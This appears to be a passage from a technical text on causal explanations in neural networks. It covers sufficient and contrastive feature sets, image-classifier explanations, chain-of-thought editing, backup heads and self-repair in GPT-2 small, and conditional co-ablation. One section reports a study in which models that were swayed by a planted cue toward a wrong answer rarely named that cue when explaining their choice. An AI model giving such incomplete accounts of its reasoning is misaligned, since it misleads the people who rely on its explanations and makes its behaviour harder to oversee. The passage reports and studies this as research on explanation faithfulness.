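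The but-for test therefore takes little compute for a single feature. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so one extra run of the network shows whether the feature was necessary, and n + 1 runs, including the original, are enough to test n such features one at a time. With a numerical feature, such as income in pounds, a single extra run is conclusive only if the output changes.

Changing one feature at a time misses the home and the guarantor, because either one is enough to keep the output the same. Finding them requires changing both at once. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs to try and about 166 million triples. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that for neural networks it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k features can alter the output, so no method can do this quickly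 in every case unless P = NP.

The table also shows that every contrastive set shares a member with every sufficient reason. If a contrastive set C and a sufficient reason S had no member in common, we could alter the output by changing C while keeping S fixed, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set that shares a member with every contrastive set is sufficient, because otherwise the features outside it would form a contrastive set that shares no member with it.

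Each family can therefore be computed from the other. The minimal contrastive sets are {I} and {H, G}. A set that shares a member with both must contain I and at least one of H and G, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {I, H} and {I, G}. Conversely, a set that shares a member with both {I, H} and {I, G} must contain either I or both H and G, which gives back {I} and {H, G}. Mathematicians call a set that shares a member with every set in a family a "hitting set". Bassan and colleagues credit this relation between the two families to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, and it also holds for the parts of a circuit.

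When the features don't depend on one another, the minimal contrastive sets are also the actual causes under Halpern's modified definition. The home and the guarantor are a joint cause of the approval, like the lightning and the match in the "or" forest.

### Why small sufficient reasons are hard to find

A set of features is not a sufficient reason if even one way of filling in the other features changes the output, so to show that a set is sufficient, we have to rule out every such change. With 30 binary features, a set of 10 leaves about a million ways to fill in the rest. To find a smallest sufficient reason, we also have to search over the sets themselves, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. Barceló and colleagues show that for neural networks this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. For linear models it takes only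 polynomial time.

A common shortcut is to start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the rest remain sufficient. Every feature left at the end is needed to keep the set sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. If f = A ∨ (B ∧ C) and all three are true, dropping A first leads to {B, C}, while dropping B first leads to {A}. Each step also requires checking sufficiency, which is hard when f is a neural network.

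A decision can have many minimal sufficient reasons. If 21 people all vote yes and a majority decides, any 11 of the votes are a minimal sufficient reason. There are 352,716 such sets, although no single vote was necessary. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of a network that labels an image "cat". The ears and nose may be enough for that label, but so may the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. A tool that highlights one of these sets has not shown that the set was necessary for the label.

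It is also much harder to show that a feature was irrelevant than to show that it was necessary. An irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that checking this for a neural network is as hard as the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ₂ᵖ. By the hitting-set argument, an irrelevant feature also belongs to no minimal contrastive set, so it is not part of any actual cause. A complete list of input causes may omit only irrelevant features, so it is hard to verify that a list is complete, even without considering the network's internals.

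### Image classifiers

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, apply these ideas to images with tens of thousands of pixels. They give each pixel a yes-or-no variable, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if they mask it. In their experiments, masking sets the pixel to 0. They then look for several kinds of set, each with no smaller part that would do:

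| Kind of set | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Give the original class when all other pixels are masked |
| Necessary | Lose the original class when these pixels alone are masked |
| Complete | Both of the above |
| δ-complete | Both, with at least δ times the original confidence |
| 1-complete | Both, with the same confidence as the original image |

"Necessary" here describes a set of pixels as a whole, and no single pixel in it has to be necessary. The set is a contrastive set in which masking is the only change allowed. "Sufficient" is weaker than in the loan example, because the pixels only have to produce the class against one blank background, not with every possible filling of the other pixels. Kelly and Chockler show the difference with an image in which a small set of pixels is enough for the class "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same image changes the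 class to "eft", a young newt. The whole image is again classified as "ladybug".

Because of such reversals, a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixels in common. Suppose pixel 1 alone gives "ladybug", pixels 1 and 3 give "eft", and all three give "ladybug". Then {1} is sufficient and {2} is necessary, because masking pixel 2 leaves pixels 1 and 3, which changes the output to "eft". This could not happen if pixel 1 gave "ladybug" regardless of which other pixels were visible.

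Exact answers are infeasible to compute for images of this size, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. A tool called ReX first ranks the pixels by their influence on the class. The algorithm then goes down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and masking the same pixel in the original. It stops when the model assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. To reach 1-completeness, it adds "adjustment pixels" until the confidence matches that of the original image, by default to four decimal places.

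The experiments covered ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t on three collections of images, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and δ-complete sets. MobileNet needed more pixels than the other two for sufficiency but few adjustment pixels, because its δ-complete sets were already close to the original confidence. On an A100 graphics processor, the whole procedure took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 seconds for Swin_t.

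Some of the differences come from the ranking. Across models and collections, the sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and about 14% with that of LIME, another explanation tool. With a third tool, Grad-CAM, they averaged about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,500 on Swin_t. A poor ranking adds unnecessary pixels, so the size of a set found this way is only an upper limit on how many pixels the network needs.

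The three rankings agreed much better on 1-complete sets, which took up between 53% and 59% of the image. Matching the confidence is a far stricter requirement than keeping the class. ResNet50 classified one image as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient pixels gave a confidence of only 0.04. The δ-complete pixels gave 0.757, and masking them changed the label to "toilet seat". The 1-complete set took up 82% of the image, including adjustment pixels that *lowered* the confidence to 0.6. These adjustment pixels help to explain the confidence, but they are not reasons for the label "washbasin".

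### Can pixels vary independently?

All of this assumes that we can change one pixel without changing the others. Chockler and Halpern adopt the assumption because it makes explanations much easier to compute, but they say it is generally untrue. For example, if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below them should show an eye.

They also give an example with the same structure as the story of Suzy and Billy. Two pixels have power, but whenever the first is on, it turns the second off. The classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. Masking the first pixel leaves both dark, so the first pixel looks necessary. But if someone had cut the power to the first pixel, the second would have come on and the label would still have been "active".

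Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defend the assumption that pixels are independent. They argue that a classifier receives image data rather than the object pictured, and that covering one pixel in the data doesn't change any other. They also consider an image with a coloured patch over part of it a valid input. They make an exception for networks said to learn causes as well as correlations, where assuming independence might give inaccurate results.

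The two positions suit different questions. If we want to know why the network gave this label to these pixel values, treating the pixels as independent is correct, because nothing in an ordinary classifier ties one input pixel to another. To know whether the label would have been the same for a cat without ears, we need a model of cats. Even for the first question, masking has the same drawback as setting activations to zero. Setting 96% of an image's pixels to 0, unlike covering part of it with a patch, produces something that is no longer much like a photograph.

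### Editing written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Once written, each step is part of the text that the model reads when it produces the answer, so researchers can edit it like any other input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tried four common edits on Llama-3.1-8B with logic questions from a set called LogiQA. They measured how far each edit changed a score for the answer, where 1 is the largest possible change:

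| Edit | Size of the average change |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | 0.65 |
| Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots | 0.65 |
| Put a mistake in one step and let the model rewrite the rest | 0.40 |
| Reword the opening and let the model rewrite the rest | 0.04 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots was no better than cutting it short, so the model wasn't merely benefiting from having more text in which to compute. The exact wording didn't matter much either. Wang and colleagues also used training to remove the knowledge in a single reasoning step from the model's weights. This changed the answer for 22% of steps.

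Deleting a step can leave the answer unchanged even though the model used the step. Suppose a model is asked how many pens are in 12 boxes of 3, plus 4 loose ones. It writes "12 × 3 = 36", then "36 + 4 = 40", and answers 40. If we delete only the first step, the answer is still 40, because the second step already contains the 36. If we also delete the second step and let the model continue, it may do the multiplication again. If we instead require an immediate answer, it may work out 40 without writing anything. In these cases the first step looks unnecessary in all three tests, but the model may well have copied the 36 from it.

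This is another case of preemption, because the model's ability to redo the sum is a backup cause, like Billy's rock. A better test is to change the 36 to 35 and let the model continue. If it writes "35 + 4 = 39", it used the number from the first step. If it writes 40, it may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

Deletion also moves every later word to an earlier position, which matters when researchers patch activations from one run into another. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had to discard an early result because deleting a sentence had misaligned the two runs. The corrected test replaced the sentence with neutral text of the same length.

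### Features shared by reasoning and answer

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues looks inside the model. They ran each question twice, once with an immediate answer and once with written reasoning first, and kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. At the position where the model gives its answer, they used the same sparse autoencoder to list the active features in both runs. They then removed the features common to both lists from the run *without* written reasoning and recorded the fall in the probability of the answer. These are the averages across layers:

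| Model | LogiQA (logic) | OpenbookQA (science) | ARC-Easy (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

Overlap by itself predicted these effects poorly. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, barely more than chance.

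As controls, Wang and colleagues removed random features that were active in only one of the runs. One control matched the number of shared features, and another matched the total size of the change to the activation. They describe the control effects as close to zero, which is true for only some of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, removing random features that were active only in the immediate-answer run lowered the probability by 0.20, more than half the effect of removing the shared features.

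The controls were also hard to match. On LogiQA, Llama-3.1-8B had on average 13.4 shared features and only 4.2 that were active in the immediate-answer run alone, too few for a control of equal size. The arithmetic questions allow a fairer comparison, since the unshared features outnumbered the shared ones in four of the five models. The shared features still caused a larger fall. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.12, against 0.02 for the random features.

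But it is less clear that these features are important because they are shared. Removing the same number of the strongest features in the immediate-answer run, shared or not, had about the same effect. Some shared features are also generic, appearing on more than 90% of questions. When Wang and colleagues removed only the other shared features, the full effect remained in the Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA.

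They also tested sufficiency by keeping only the shared features and deleting the rest of the activation. On average, this restored the answer's probability almost exactly, while random sets of active features restored 45% of it. But for Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, random features restored 92%.

The features in this experiment may well be necessary for the immediate answer. But the experiment doesn't show that any written step was necessary, because Wang and colleagues removed the features from a run that had no written steps. They report similar effects when they removed the shared features from the run with reasoning, but again only at the position of the answer. Those features could have been active without any help from the reasoning.

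### Does an explanation use the cue that caused the answer?

Eftekharizadeh studied explanations that a model gives after answering. To introduce a known cause, the experiment added a sentence before each multiple-choice question saying "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)," where X was always a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B.

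Each question was run with and without the cue, so these figures also give some information about individual questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the cue was necessary for the wrong answer on at least 68% of the questions. The cue was not necessary on some others, since the models chose X about 22% of the time without it.

The models rarely admitted this. Asked "Why did you choose (X)?", they mentioned the cue in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of their explanations respectively. Silence doesn't settle whether the cue influenced the explanation, because a model could use it without naming it. Eftekharizadeh therefore kept the answer fixed at X, changed the cue to name another wrong option, and looked for the effect inside the run that produces the explanation. Each of three tests came with a control in which the identity of the cue played no part:

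| Test | Apparent evidence | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the components that matter most to the explanation | A few carry much of the cue's effect | Random components of the same type and layer | The top ones had only 1.85 times the effect, below the required 2 |
| Patch activations from the answering run into the explaining run | The predicted next word shifts by 0.194 | Activations from a run with the other cue | A nearly identical shift of 0.189 |
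| Find a direction that encodes which option the cue named, and erase it | The direction predicts the cue's effect on activations very well (R² of 0.94 to 0.97) | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | 61% to 76% of the largest effect |

Eftekharizadeh dropped the first two tests during development and ran only the third on held-out questions in several models. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction clearly did more than erasing a random direction with similar statistics. With only that control, the test would have looked like a success, but the control with scrambled labels showed that most of the effect came from the fitting procedure. The effect was negligible in Qwen3-8B and undetectable in Qwen3-1.7B.

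A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test, in which the direction's value came from a run with the other cue. But the edits along the cue direction were about 3 times as large as those along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as those along the random one, which could explain the result. The swap also changes both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so even a pass with edits of equal size would not show which change mattered.

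Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanation's use of the cue is "not established", and a stronger conclusion would be wrong given the size of the effects. The largest effect of erasing the direction was 0.0028, on a scale where 1 is the shift in the explanation's next-word prediction when the cue is swapped. The swap does shift the prediction, so nearly all of its influence must travel by routes that the edit left open. The edit changed one direction at one position in one early layer, and the cue was still available to the model in the prompt.

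## Testing internal components when others can take over

An edit can leave an output unchanged because the information still reaches the output by another route. Some internal components also change what they compute when another component is missing. A removal test then measures the change in output after the rest of the network has adjusted, so a component that was mainly responsible for the output can look unnecessary. The best-documented case occurs when GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

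### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour through the network's 144 attention heads. On 100,000 prompts of this kind, the network scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another prompt, but only along chosen paths. For example, the new value might go straight to the logits without passing through other heads. The other prompt had three unrelated names, so no name in it was the obvious answer. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

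| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Do the same, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads (3) | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
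| Negative name-mover heads (2) | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads (8) | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers was strong. In a copying test, each of the three ranked the name it was given among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking for missed copies. They expected removing all three name movers at once to break the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged network and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects as backups. Four of these closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

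The MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately and are not part of the circuit, posed a similar problem. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together made the network unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that later work has widely reused. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole network M, and let F(C) be the average logit difference of the circuit C when every head outside C is set to its average over the three-name prompts. The notation C \ K means C without the components in K.

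- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a network contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that consists only of C₁ is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete. If the removed set K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers correctly through C₂. The circuit containing both chains passes this test. It is also minimal, because once one chain is removed, removing any component of the other destroys the behaviour.

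Minimality therefore requires only that a component be necessary once some other components have been removed, even if it wasn't necessary in the network as it actually ran. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition were permissive in the same way, since they allowed contingencies that never happened.

The circuit of 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it reproduced 87% of the network's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Someone who checked only faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit, even though it was the worse explanation.

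The larger circuit passed the completeness test when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. A greedy search that added components to K one at a time to maximize the gap found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion. In the minimality test, every component had an effect of at least 1% of the original difference for some choice of K.

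### Eleven heads, removed separately and together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the effect of redundancy among the name movers and backups more precisely. It calls the three name movers the "primary" heads and sets the outputs of removed heads to zero. On the paper's prompts, the intact model has a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the falls when removed one at a time | Fall when removed together | Ratio |
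|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

When either group is removed, the other can still perform the same function. Removing both does 1.9 times the damage expected from their individual effects, while removing random sets of the same size produces no such excess.

With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, and the network still scores the right name higher on 71% of prompts. On those prompts, "Mary" can score above "John" without the eleven heads, which are together necessary only for a stricter event, such as a large logit difference.

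A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logits through the residual stream, without passing through later components. In the intact network, the primary heads directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, and the eight known backups add 0.57. When the primary heads are removed, the backups' contribution rises to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation by heads.

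### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the right word's logit after a head is removed, and ΔDE is the change in that head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

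Compensation for removed components occurs across different networks and tasks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often responded by contributing more to the answer. In the middle layers, all forms of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda found that several model families also compensated for the removal of individual attention heads on ordinary text. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overshot, so the right word's logit rose after they removed a head that had supported it.

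Self-repair has at least three sources, and only one of them involves backups.

The first is that later components take over the missing one's function, as the backup name movers do.

The second is that later components stop offsetting it. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This counts as self-repair under the definition, but the removal test still measures the head's effect correctly, because its net contribution was 0.3x. Often a few neurons account for much of this repair, but which neurons they are varies from word to word. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the words studied.

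The third source is layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that pushed in the same direction as the rest of the network makes the stream shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

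Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component changed its output.

The same formula shows why the logit difference is a safer measure here. If the difference is 3 instead of 15, the first term is only 0.06. Apart from constant terms, rescaling multiplies both names' logits by the same factor, so it can't change which is higher.

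The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the relevant words when the replacement was resampled, 99% when it was the mean and 100% when it was zero. On average across many heads, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a rough guide, and elsewhere they call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a different fraction.

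It is less clear why networks have backups, since nobody removes their attention heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, was the cause. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Another hypothesis is that many heads can do the same job, and each acts only if an earlier head hasn't already done it. Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on the two-name task. After three passes through the data, one of the backups behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct effect had risen from 0.4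 to 1.8. A head can therefore be a backup in one network or task and play another role elsewhere. The hypothesis doesn't fit every head, since induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to get repaired.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component that acted is responsible for an output, or the ones that would have compensated, and suggest that the theory of actual causes could help. Another experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* comes close to the test this requires. Removing the primary heads lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Also freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run lowers it to 1.72.

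If we treat these averages as if they came from a single prompt, the primary heads fail the but-for test for the event "the logit difference is at least 2", because the difference is still 2.29 without them. But removing them prevents the event if we hold the backups at their actual values. They therefore meet the second condition of Halpern's modified definition, just as Suzy's throw did once we held fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. To call all three heads together an actual cause, we would also have to check that no smaller group of them meets this condition.

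### Conditional co-ablation

This test requires knowing which heads to freeze. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for them by asking which components matter more once the primary heads are gone. The analyst supplies a primary set S, and the method then scores every other head u:

1. Run the intact network and record its logits, z₀.
2. Remove u alone and record the change in the logits, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
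3. Put u back, remove the whole of S, and record the logits, z(S).
4. Remove u as well and record the further change, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
5. Compute the score, E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighting each word by its probability in the intact network and averaging over prompts. E is therefore zero when every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change leaves the probabilities the same. With three primary heads and 141 candidates, the method needs 284 runs over the set of prompts.

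A network with one primary component s and one backup b shows how this works. Both are active, with a value of 1, and the output is

y = s + (1 − s)b

| Removed | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| s | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| s and b | 0 | 1 |

The interaction between s and b is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone, which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the interaction accounts for the whole joint effect. Once s is gone, removing b lowers y by 1, which equals b's original effect (0) plus the interaction (1).

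With three primary heads, a backup can interact with each head (three terms), each pair (three terms) and all three together (one term). The difference δ(u | S) − δ(u) is exactly the sum of these seven terms. Measuring only the interactions with single primary heads would take about twice as many runs as measuring this difference, and would miss the other four terms.

The same example proves that some scores can't distinguish b from a component with no influence on y. We add a third component, n, which is also active with a value of 1 but has no influence on y. In the intact network, b and n have the same activation, removing either one alone leaves y unchanged, and the derivative of y is 0 with respect to both (for b, it is 1 − s = 0). Any score based only on these three quantities must therefore rate b and n equally, even though once s is removed, removing b changes y by 1 and removing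 n still has no effect.

### Recovering the known backups

The test on GPT-2 small measured how highly the method ranked the eight documented backup heads. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Growth in effect after removing the primary heads | 0.941 |
| Effect after removing the primary heads, without subtracting the original effect | 0.758 |
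| Best of the usual attribution methods on the intact network | 0.665 |
| Growth in effect after removing the wrong three heads | 0.40 |

The last row is a control for the amount of damage. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to how much damage is done. The score rose to 0.983 when the researchers held the normalisation factors fixed, so rescaling doesn't explain the result either.

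Although the method scores 0.941, an analyst would see only four documented backups among its top eight heads. The documented list may be incomplete, though. After the primary heads were removed, freezing the method's top eight took away 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, so at least some of the unlisted heads seem to take part in the repair.

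The proof also doesn't rule out detecting backups in an intact network. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the primary heads scored 0.93, both without removing anything. The first method requires knowing in advance what the primary heads do, which conditional co-ablation doesn't require.

Next, the researchers tested whether adding the method's top eight heads made an incomplete circuit behave more like the network. They measured incompleteness by removing the primary heads from both the circuit and the network and comparing how far the logit difference fell in each. A circuit without backup heads scored 0.47, and adding the eight heads lowered its score to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50, and the documented circuit scored 0.30.

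This requirement is much weaker than the 2022 completeness criterion, because it applies to one set K instead of all of them. A low score also doesn't show that a circuit contains the right components. The method that skips the subtraction reached 0.18, the best score, with a set that included only one documented backup.

The results on other models are weaker. In eight models of 160 million to 8 billion parameters, the researchers took four induction heads as the primary set and measured how well the model continued repeated sequences. Removing the primary set and the ten heads chosen by the method did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the primary set and ten random heads. But ranking heads by their individual effects did better than the method on three of the eight models, and one gradient-based method had a slightly higher average. In a separate set of 12 tests, the scores agreed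 with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The method's main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set. Omitting relevant components does less harm than including unrelated ones. One of the three name movers was enough for a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the set lowered the score to 0.74. For the two-name task, path patching could identify the name movers because they write directly to the logits. A component that acts only through other components cannot be identified this way because it has no direct effect on the logits.

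### Are redundant causes systematically missed?

Mueller argued in 2024 that this is a general weakness of interpretability research. Most methods change one component at a time and keep those that affect the output. If several components can each produce the effect, changing any one of them does little, so the method may discard them all. Redundancy is common in neural networks, and people can often prune much of a network with little loss. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise concludes that activations may have helped to cause a model's behaviour even if changing them doesn't alter it.

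Mueller argues that missing a few causes matters even when there are so many to search through, because the omissions are unlikely to be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will keep missing the same kinds.

Mueller considers preemption easier to handle than overdetermination, because researchers can remove the causes they know and see what then becomes important, as conditional co-ablation does. But Mueller also assumes that ordinary removal would find the first cause, which is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, as in the case of Suzy and Billy, removing either cause alone leaves the output unchanged, so ordinary removal finds neither. In overdetermination, all the causes act at once, so there is no obvious one to remove first.

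A stronger objection is that effects in neural networks are matters of degree. A component that adds 0.3 to a logit difference can be detected even if the answer would have been the same without it. Mueller grants that when several components promote the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each can be detected on its own. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair rarely changes which components belong in a circuit, except in borderline cases.

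In some circuits, the effects of removing components one at a time add up to more than the effect of removing them all together. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studies the components that lead language models to overstate their confidence. Removing the top ten together had a much larger effect than removing any one of them, but a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Several AND gates whose outputs add up could produce this pattern. Removing one input to a gate turns off its output, so removing its other inputs has no further effect, but removing an input to a different gate does.

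Mueller has two answers. First, contributions don't always add up, so finer measurement doesn't help in the case of the two neurons that each drive a third close to its maximum. Second, researchers usually turn their graded measurements back into a yes-or-no decision by keeping only components above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and ten components contribute 0.4 each, the resulting circuit includes none of them, although together they contribute 4.

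The second answer is a criticism of thresholds, and lowering the threshold would address it but make the circuit larger. The first answer is more serious, but its importance depends on how often such saturation happens in practice.

### Has simultaneous overdetermination been found?

When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Whether that is still true depends on the kind of effect.

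If the effect is a yes-or-no event, two components can overdetermine it even when their contributions simply add up. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and everything else contributes −1, for a total of 3. Removing one head leaves a difference of 1, so the answer is still "Mary". Removing both leaves −1, and the answer changes. Neither head is necessary for the answer, though a graded test that measures the change in the logit difference would find both.

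This is probably common when a model is confident. After Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further, its average logit difference was 11.56. A head with a direct effect of 1.8 could hardly be necessary for that model's answer unless it also acted through other heads.

For graded effects, the evidence has to rule out preemption. Removing a group can do more damage than the separate removals suggest even when there is preemption, as happens with the primary and backup name movers, so that pattern isn't enough. A better test is to remove one component while freezing the others at the values they had in the original run. The output then changes if the others are dormant backups, but not if they were already producing the effect.

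The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small in 2025 come closest to passing. Changing a single connection affects only what one later component receives, so the other inputs to that component can't respond. This makes it plausible that both inputs to such a gate were active and either was enough. But components further downstream could still compensate, and the method for sorting the gates also has weaknesses.

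*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model built with units that compute logical operations. Removing one unit's output changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log probability, while removing a block of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Units in the same layer run in parallel, so one can't respond to the removal of another. This makes overdetermination more likely than preemption, though later layers might compensate for the loss of one unit but not of a whole block.

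*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also infers redundancy, but its result can be explained without it. When fifteen sparse features that respond to names in the two-name task were removed together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Each feature responds mainly to one name, and removing it had almost no effect on prompts where another name was the answer. Most of the fifteen removals were therefore irrelevant on any given prompt, and the one that mattered lowered the logit difference by an average of only 0.67.

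*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) asks whether separate parts of a set of neurons can each do the whole set's job. Its example is a model that is given a city and identifies its state, then the state's capital. Even if each part can do the job alone, one of them may have been an inactive backup in the intact run.

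## Joining single causes into a trace from input to output

A list of necessary components doesn't show how they are connected. Suppose two components, P and Q, both have a value of 1, and removing either one lowers the output y from 1 to 0. They might form a chain, in which P feeds Q and only Q feeds the output (Q = P and y = Q). Or they might act separately on an output that needs both (y = P ∧ Q). Removing one component at a time can't distinguish these networks, but removing P while holding Q at 1 can. The output then stays at 1 in the chain and falls to 0 in the other network.

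A causal trace therefore needs evidence about edges, the connections between components, as well as about the components themselves.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit for the two-name prompts in GPT-2 small. To test whether one attention head directly affects another, they took three steps:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and record what every head outputs.
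2. Compute what the later head would receive if the earlier head had its output from the second prompt and all other heads kept their original outputs.
3. Give the later head this input, recompute everything after it, and measure the logit difference.

The MLP layers between the two heads respond to the change, so an edge in this circuit means only that the effect doesn't pass through another attention head.

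A head has three kinds of input. It compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, which determines where it attends, and then copies values from there. Wang and colleagues tested these inputs separately as they worked back from the logits:

| Where the edge ends | Heads with large effects |
|---|---|
| The logits | Three name movers and two negative name movers |
| The name movers' queries | Four S-inhibition heads |
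| The S-inhibition heads' values | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads |
| The induction heads' keys | Two previous-token heads |

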